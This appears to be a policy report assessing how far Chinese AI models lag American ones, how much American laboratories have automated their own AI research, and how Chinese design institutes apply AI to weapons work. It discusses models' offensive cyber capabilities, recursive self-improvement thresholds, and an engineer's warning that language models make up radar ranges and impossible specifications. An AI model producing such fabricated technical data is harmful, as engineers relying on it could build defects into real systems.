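CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from records of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times V4's odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

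On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. The table shows some of CAISI's own results for V4 and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an American model about two months older. The first three tests have public questions, and the last two are held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep private.

| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
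| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 63% | 46% |

The two models are about equal on average on the public tests, but V4 is 16 or 17 points behind on the held-out tests. One explanation is that V4's training data included published questions, or close copies of them, so the model partly recalled answers it should have worked out. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar pattern across Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he put them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, and that he thought the laboratories might be teaching to the test without realising it.

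Training on the test questions may not explain the whole difference. The held-out tests also demand different skills, and two good models can score about the same on an easier test because both are close to full marks. Either way, an analyst who relied on public scores would have judged V4 to be closer to the frontier than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in mid-2026 UK AISI estimated the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate is a range because the lag depends on the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow cyber tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on other tasks. CAISI (2026) found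 that the same model lagged by about four months on cyber tasks and six overall.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Cipher Brief (2026) gave Epoch's estimate of the general gap as close to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch's newer cyber index puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

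| Source of the estimate | Model and subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4, April 2026, general | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4, April 2026, general | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, general | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, mid-2026, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026, cyber | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, late 2026, general | About 6½ |

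These figures do not show the gap closing steadily. They come from different tests, and some cover all open-weight models while others cover only Chinese ones. The lag is also smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and then grows by a month every month until the next one.

Late in 2026, observers disagreed about whether the American lead was shrinking or growing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cyber operations. It cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That implies a lag of about five months in one skill, which is not far from Epoch's six to seven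 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, argued that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Percentage comparisons are harder to interpret. In October a Bloomberg analyst put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind, a gap that The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported as a record low. The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a single set of tests. The two models did about equally well on those tests, but the figure does not measure how long a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up.

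A model's overall score can conceal a large gap in a skill with obvious military uses. K3 ranked third overall but was far behind the best American models in joint British and American tests of cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers could run only a few evaluations on K3.

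### Copies of American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale without permission (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies had since at least late 2024 used resellers and pools of shared accounts to extract billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained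 this way.

Beijing rejected the accusations, and some details in the advisory do not fit the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but not for the R1 that surprised people in January. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used this data only late in training. None of this shows that the general accusation is false, but the advisory is a poor guide to how much of R1's capability DeepSeek copied.

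An ability copied through distillation is as usable as an original one, so analysts have no reason to discount it when assessing what a model can do today. But a rival that relies on distillation may be unable to keep up if American companies cut off access, or to overtake them by the same method. Copying may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak cyber results fit the distillation allegations, though Moonshot may also not have trained K3 much for cyber work.

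In September Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to its model Claude. If that is true, someone testing a Chinese company's online service might have unknowingly tested an American model and mistaken its performance for the Chinese model's. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 by running the published weights on computers it rented, which also kept its private test questions from DeepSeek.

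American companies can often detect distillation while it happens. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. The requests could also be an indicator, because they show which abilities a rival wants and has not yet built.

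### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these tests cover only models that outsiders can reach, and CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models on both sides. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap may be smaller than the published one. It could also be larger, because American laboratories hold back their best models too, as with Mythos Preview.

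This stage is unusually easy to watch because most leading Chinese AI companies, unlike Soviet missile designers, have openly released models that Washington can test. An indicator list that relies on these releases would lose its best source if they stopped, probably just when analysts most needed it.

### Testing the indicators

The obvious candidates for an indicator list at this stage are a very large training run, a growing stock of advanced chips, high scores on held-out tests, and a halt to publication or open release.

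**Training compute.** An indicator that tracked how much computing a developer used to train a model would have missed R1, because DeepSeek got so much out of 2,048 weakened chips. It would also have missed the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that the two share the same base model and that every gain came from further training on top of it. AI Frontiers argues that watchers should follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as computing. DeepSeek's papers made that possible before R1, but it would be much harder with a laboratory that had stopped publishing.

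A large stock of chips shows what a country could train and run, much as factory capacity showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. But chip counts are a poor guide to the quality of a country's best model. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about sixteen times China's, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. Chips matter more for running many copies of a model at once, and so for automated research. Chip counts can also cause false alarms. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes the purchases for a race to superintelligence. Official approvals are even less reliable than purchases. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that none had arrived because Beijing was steering its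 companies towards domestic suppliers.

Other inputs are weaker still. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot replace missing chips. She also finds little sign that talent is generally returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

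**Held-out test scores** are the best evidence of what a model can do, and they corrected the impression that V4 was two months behind. But they come late, because testers must first have the model. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and the joint report on K3 took a week. CNAS has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That would save a few weeks of usable lead time but would not show what a laboratory has kept private.

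**A halt to publication or open release.** Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company tested the model with security partners and then published the weights as planned, so an analyst who treated any delay as a sign of military secrecy would have raised a false alarm. A lasting halt at several laboratories at once, without a commercial reason, would be much stronger evidence of such secrecy. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a halt could also plausibly be commercial, since open models earn little and Chinese companies have begun to charge large users for licences.

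### Why a strong model says little about military intent

Chinese companies would build the best models they can for commercial reasons alone. Suppose that a country planning a breakout is certain to have a near-frontier model, and that a country with China's AI industry but no such plan has one 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so an analyst who had put the chance of a breakout at 2 per cent should raise it to about 2.2 per cent. American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet test flights of 1957, but it is probably greater here, because countries rarely build intercontinental missiles for commercial reasons.

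Publishing the weights is, if anything, slight evidence against a secret plan, because it lets the other side study and use the model too. But the armed forces could still adapt the same model in private or use a different one.

Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that DeepSeek's models had become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its healthcare, and Chinese companies are legally obliged to assist the state. Healthcare is still far removed from weapons, however. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a laboratory lead of a few months means little to them. If that is right, whether weapons designers have begun to use the models China already has matters more for warning than whether China lags by four months or eight.

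## Automated research: what American laboratories' own measurements show

Automated research, the second stage of a breakout, could shorten every later stage, because better models would arrive sooner and could help engineers design a weapon, plan a production line or write training simulations. Some stages would shorten less than others, since building factories and training recruits takes time however good the model is.

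Even a partial speed-up would greatly shorten an observer's usable lead time. Suppose a rival needs 24 months to get from a frontier model to a fielded force, half of it for research and design and half for production and training. An observer who needs nine months to detect the signs, assess them and decide has 15 months of usable lead time. If automation doubles the speed of research and design, the rival's schedule shrinks by a quarter to 18 months, which cuts the observer's usable lead time by two-fifths to nine months.

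American laboratories publish the most about how far they have automated their own research, so their figures are the best guide to what a rival's automation would look like from inside its laboratories.

### How the laboratories measure automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. None of the work Anthropic measured had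 reached AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from its own work records, including Slack messages, and outsiders cannot reproduce them. The rise may also exaggerate the underlying change. By August more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, so a modest improvement in Claude, or in how much staff trusted it, could move many tasks to AL4 at once. The index also measures only who does the work and not how fast it gets done.

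The same problem affects Anthropic's best-known figure. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its production codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A widely shared post turned this into a claim that 80 per cent of the company's engineers had "moved to agents" (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out that the figure is a share of code and doesn't measure how many engineers have done so.

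It is also a poor measure of speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but according to The Decoder this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. If writing code were half of an engineer's work and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster.

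OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announcing that it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had chosen the goal, written the definition and judged its own success.

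Most of OpenAI's evidence concerned effort and spending. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Failed agent work adds to these totals as much as successful work does.

The time horizon is the only main measure that comes from outside the laboratories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Anthropic cites METR's result for Mythos Preview, which was "at least" 16 hours, or two working days, and close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. A further acceleration could therefore go unrecorded until METR has longer tasks.

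A laboratory cannot necessarily leave its research to a model with a long time horizon. If a system fails half of its two-day tasks, somebody has to check its work to find the failures. If those failures were independent, it would complete two such tasks in a row only about a quarter of the time. The time horizon also measures performance on test tasks. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests of this kind, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

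That evidence often comes from staff surveys. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, the document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of such gains, and an influential study of early-2025 tools found that AI had made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and different wording. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI might speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

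So even the people with full access to the records and the staff disagree about how much faster the work has become. But all the measures rose steeply during 2026.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Better models help researchers build better models, and the crucial question is whether this loop can keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Claude led a quarter of the work and people still did or closely directed the rest, which is consistent with that finding.

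Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how strong the loop would have to be. Their model turns on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

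1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines researchers and computing. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.
2. The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by how the index rises with training compute, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which enters the formula as 6.5 because the formula uses natural logarithms.
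3. The research gain per point must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that rate the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency are just enough to double research effort, which keeps the growth rate from falling.

The real productivity gain per point appears to be smaller than 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff are right that they have since become four times as productive, each point corresponds to a compound gain of about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

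This result is sensitive to the growth in efficiency assumed in the first step. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent. The table shows how the result changes.

| Assumed speed-up since February 2025 | Gain per index point | Above the 15% threshold? | Above the 7% threshold? |
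|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR's survey, low) | 2% | No | No |
| 2 times (METR's survey, high) | 4% | No | No |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | No | Yes |

The loop passes the threshold only on the most generous reading of both numbers, and there are reasons to doubt that reading. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

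The calculation averages over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest point may be worth more than 9 per cent. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Some of the evidence points that way. In April 2026 Anthropic compared the research decisions of Mythos Preview with those of human researchers, and the model did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

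The argument against such an acceleration is that another bottleneck would soon slow the loop. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. It quickly clears the low branches and leaves the high ones to people, so its early harvest is a poor guide to what it will pick later. Computing power could be another limit. New algorithms must be tested on chips, and there is evidence that many of them help mainly in very large training runs. A laboratory with excellent automated researchers but no new chips might accumulate ideas it could not use.

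An acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making code run faster, and these skills directly help AI research. Skill at messier work might lag behind. This matters for a breakout because a laboratory could improve its models very quickly at checkable tasks without becoming much better at military problems such as finding out why a rocket bursts in flight.

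An observer also cannot simply wait for progress to speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. In this model, a laboratory can pass that point before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid for a time while the number is still below one. The pace of new releases is therefore weak evidence for or against automation.

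### What an outsider could see

An analyst watching a rival's laboratory can't see its Slack messages or the bills for its AI agents. The best candidate signs of automated research visible from outside are computing power kept for internal use, a growing gap between internal and released models, less publication, changes in hiring, and faster algorithmic gains. Each could also have an ordinary cause, which for most of these signs is at least as likely as automation.

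A laboratory that automates its research needs computing for its agents and for the experiments they run. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. But laboratories already used most of their research computing internally before agents were much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of models it released, and the other 90 per cent for experiments. An observer should therefore expect any ambitious developer to have a large data centre that serves few customers. The hundredfold growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding agents was a much more specific sign of automation, but it happened within existing research computing, and the public knows of it because OpenAI announced it.

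The gap between internal and released models matters because laboratories use their best internal model for research. A chart from OpenAI shows that median daily spending on agents per researcher rose from around $150–165 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), who writes about AI and programming, guessed that the jump began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had the model several weeks before the public did. A higher price per request could explain part of the rise.

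Delays of this length are normal because companies test their models before release, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for a reason of this kind. A gap of a year would be harder to explain innocently. But an outsider cannot measure the gap without knowing what the laboratory has, and OpenAI published the chart only after the event.

A fall in publication is easy to see, but commercial secrecy explains it better than automation does. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that the most capable models had become the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on automation, so a laboratory can reveal more about its pace even as it becomes more secretive about its methods.

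Hiring could provide better evidence. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, observes that few researchers can advance the frontier. A government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. If several leading researchers left their posts together and stopped publishing, their departure would be hard to explain away. It would point to a state programme, but would not show whether that programme was automating research.

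Automation within a company would show up differently, perhaps in its hiring. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so a laboratory that stopped hiring and still kept up with its competitors might be using agents instead of hiring people. But it seems about as likely that it ran short of money or already had enough staff.

Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency would be the most direct sign, because they are what automated research is meant to produce. An analyst would look for models that improve much faster than the computing used to train them. But the normal rate is too uncertain for this comparison. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the true figure is 3 and a laboratory doubles its pace, the factor becomes 9, which is still near the bottom of that range.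 Reliable information on how much computing developers use for training has also been scarce since 2024.

Other causes can produce the same effect. Distillation lets a laboratory gain ability without inventing anything, and better training data can look like a better algorithm. DeepSeek's V3 was a striking gain in efficiency at a time when agents could do little research. Still, if an analyst could estimate a laboratory's computing, large gains there over several generations of models would be harder to explain by ordinary causes than any of the other signs. This evidence would also come late, since the analyst would have to wait for those models.

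Combining the five signs adds less evidence than it might seem, because they can share a cause other than automation. If each were one and a half times as likely with heavy automation as without it, and they were independent, all five together would be about 7.6 times as likely. But a company in a fierce commercial race would also buy more computing, publish less, hold models back, hire differently and look for cheaper ways to train, so most of the five signs would count as a single piece of evidence.

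### The view from RAND and the Chinese laboratories

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They want the laboratories to track it internally, in standard formats that they could share if coordination became necessary. Inferring automation from indirect signs visible outside the laboratories would, they say, be "far less reliable". Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed and checked them, but this judgement fits the American evidence. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and outsiders learned the figures afterwards because Anthropic published them.

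RAND also suggests, as an example of a trigger, that planners who assume advanced AI is still far off should revise that assumption if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. It does not propose the figure as grounds for acting against a rival, and it warns against responding automatically when a threshold is crossed.

The trigger would need a precise definition before anyone could use it. By share of merged code, Anthropic had passed 50 per cent by May 2026. On its index, it had also passed 50 per cent by August if "collaborates" counts as substantial automation, but had reached only about half that level if the AI has to lead. An American analyst can see these numbers and argue about them. To get the same numbers for a rival's laboratory, the analyst would need an informant or access to its internal records. Such records would be worth looking for, because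 the analyst would learn far more from a log of what the agents do, or the budget for running them, than from a satellite photograph of the data centre.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. A rival preparing a breakout would be very unlikely to give American analysts such access.

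Much less is known about how far Chinese laboratories have automated their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, devote only a small part of their research computing to final training runs. This suggests that they run many experiments, but it doesn't show whether people or agents run them. Chinese researchers publish heavily. According to Stanford HAI, they wrote 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. It would be noticeable if they suddenly stopped publishing, though there could be the same innocent explanations as for American companies.

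Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all make models that can write software, and their own engineers presumably use them. If Chinese automation followed Anthropic's path with the same lag of six or seven months as Chinese models, then in the autumn of 2026 it would have been about where Anthropic was in early spring, when Claude led only a small share of the work. The gap could be wider if the Chinese laboratories are short of chips, or narrower if they have access to American coding tools. This estimate rests entirely on American figures, and outsiders cannot readily check it.

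## Conversion into weapons design: China's military design institutes

Outsiders know little about automation inside Chinese AI laboratories, but Chinese weapons engineers and state media have described many uses of AI in design work. They have claimed, for example, that AI allowed a year's work on a warship to be done in a day and a rocket engine to be ready to fire in two weeks. But they mostly describe one small step in a long process, and they have not named a finished weapon that AI helped to design. Their claims therefore do not show that conversion, the third stage of a breakout, is well advanced.

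### What the engineers claim

Chen's *In China, AI warship designer did nearly a year's work* reports that a military-funded team at the China Ship Design and Research Centre used AI to lay out a warship's electrical system in about a day. The team said people using the most advanced computer tools took 300 times as long. It also claimed complete accuracy on more than 400 tasks and called the system ready for use in shipbuilding. Chen mentions no ship built from the results.

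The study behind this report is probably *Ship electrical layout method using prior rules and deep neural networks* (2024), by Huang, Qin and colleagues, since the subject, the journal and the lead engineer, Luo Wei, match. It describes a program that draws wiring diagrams for ships, a much narrower task than designing a warship. The program starts from a list of which components connect to which, uses fixed rules to draw a first version, and then improves the drawing with a neural network. It works only where the wiring branches like a tree or where engineers can convert it to that form. Huang and colleagues tried it on seven drawings of one type of ship. In a larger sample, it routed the wiring of 99.1 per cent of the drawings within ten seconds.

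By Amdahl's law, speeding up one task this much may barely shorten the whole project. If wiring diagrams took up 5 per cent of a ship's design time, drawing them 300 times faster would shorten the design by just under 5 per cent. It would save no time overall if another team was working in parallel on a task that already took longer.

The best-known claim about aircraft is vaguer. Wang Yongqing, a lead designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, told a state-owned news service that his team had begun using DeepSeek's models, and the South China Morning Post spread the story. NE Herald's *China is now using DeepSeek AI model to develop advanced warplanes* quotes him on the technology's "promising potential". NDTV's *China Using DeepSeek's AI Model To Develop Advanced Warplanes* mentions a reduction in designers' tedious review work, and Defence Connect's *Aviation expert confirms DeepSeek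 usage to design, review Chinese fighter jets* adds help with mundane tasks and new ideas for research. Wang did not name any aircraft that the models had helped to design, and he did not compare the work with and without them.

A Chinese paper on stealth used an American aircraft as its worked example. Asia Times reported that the researchers tested their design method on the X-47B, an experimental drone, and suggested that the method could help with China's J-36 and J-50 fighters.

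In May 2026 the South China Morning Post ran a story headlined "AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed". The story was about rolling bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn smoothly, according to a digest of the same title from Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university. Researchers at Chongqing University had linked a language model to engineering calculators and a database of thousands of bearing records. Their system, ChatBearing, works out the loads, selects the bearings and predicts how long they will last, all in less than three minutes instead of several hours. It also reduced the total weight of the bearings. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines and on the drivetrains of electric cars. Tanks, missiles and warships all need bearings, but saving a few hours on each selection would not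 shorten a weapon's development by years.

The claim closest to new military hardware concerns a rocket engine. People's Daily's *活力中国调研行｜AI，不仅让火箭造得更快了……* (2026) reported in June that a Beijing institute for AI in science had worked with Peking University on a set of AI agents that handle an engine's design, simulation, manufacture and testing. The institute says that getting from an idea to a physical check of the engine now takes two weeks, compared with months or even years by the traditional method of building, firing and correcting. The newspaper shows a one-piece sample engine but doesn't report its thrust, how many times it has been fired, or any rocket that has flown with one.

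### From requirements to a tested weapon

Fighter designers first need to know the range and frequencies of the enemy's radars and where its missiles can hit, because these determine how stealthy the aircraft must be and how far it must fly. Language models can process and compare such data quickly, but they can also produce false data. Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer linked to the Chengdu institute that designed the J-20 fighter, warned of this in June 2026 in a journal run by the state arms company Norinco. Sözcü's *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi* lists his examples, including made-up radar ranges, materials that are too weak and aerodynamically impossible manoeuvres. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Придумывает характеристики и вооружение* (2026), he feared that unchecked output could introduce critical defects into an aircraft at the design stage. People can check the output,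 but this gets harder as the volume grows.

The next step is simulation, which lets engineers reject bad designs before they build anything. AI can speed this up by learning to imitate a slow physical calculation. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives the example of FourCastNet, a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. The paper treats weather as representative of the simulations behind modern weapons. Even if computers had kept doubling in speed every 18 months, better hardware alone would not have matched this gain until about 2045.

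Language models can also write the files that a simulation program runs. *AeroTherm-GPT* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes them for simulations of heat shields on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The paper found that general-purpose models, which write a file in a single pass, violate the engineering constraints, so its system checks, repairs and runs each file in a loop. The result is still a simulation, and engineers must then test whether the shield survives real heat.

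Materials take longer because somebody has to make them. Generous and colleagues point out that AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. That gives engineers a much longer list of candidates to make and test. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers design AI-driven platform to empower marine materials innovation* (2026) describes a laboratory in Ningbo where AI proposes materials and robots make and test them. The laboratory produced a composite of ceramic and metal that performed over 30 per cent better than conventional materials. Engineers have used drills made from it in an exploration well, 7,500 to 10,000 metres down. The drills are civilian hardware, and physical tests were still needed, though the robots made them faster.

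Prototypes then have to go through wind tunnels, firing ranges and test flights. AI can help interpret the results. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* described a Chinese system that analyses wind-tunnel experiments at very high speeds, but such a system needs data from the tunnels. Even after a first successful firing, engineers may need dozens more flights, as American analysts expected with the SS-6.

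The table shows what this means for a hypothetical ten-year missile programme. In the second column of figures, AI makes the first three steps five times faster. In the third, better simulation also halves the number of times engineers have to build and test the missile.

| Step | Years without AI | Faster early steps | Also half as much building and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
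| Design and simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Materials | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prototypes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Physical tests | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **3.5** |

Even if the first three steps took no time with AI, building and testing would still take five years. To cut the development of a whole weapon from years to months, AI would also have to eliminate most of this physical work, and no published Chinese claim comes close to showing that.

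Some military advances need much less physical work. Generous and colleagues point to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as breaking codes, designing shaped charges (explosives formed to pierce armour) and detecting submarines. They estimate that a team of six experts might need a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, AI would be the better investment even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea, provided that the attempts differed from one another. A broken code needs no new factory, and a better way to recognise submarines might run on sonar that a navy already has. A breakout based on such advances could skip most of the fourth stage.

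### Conversion or publicity

There is a reasonable case that conversion has begun, with claims from several institutions covering ships, aircraft, rocket engines and heat shields. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China shipbuilder explores AI to automate ship design*, report that engineers at a subsidiary of the state shipbuilding company have begun training small models to interpret specifications and read blueprints, and that AI already compares design standards. Zhang Xianzhe's warning may be better evidence than any of these claims, because it reflects badly on Chinese AI. He also recommends practical precautions, such as restricting models to trusted military data and having different AI systems check one another, which would be of little use if defence engineers had no plans to use language models.

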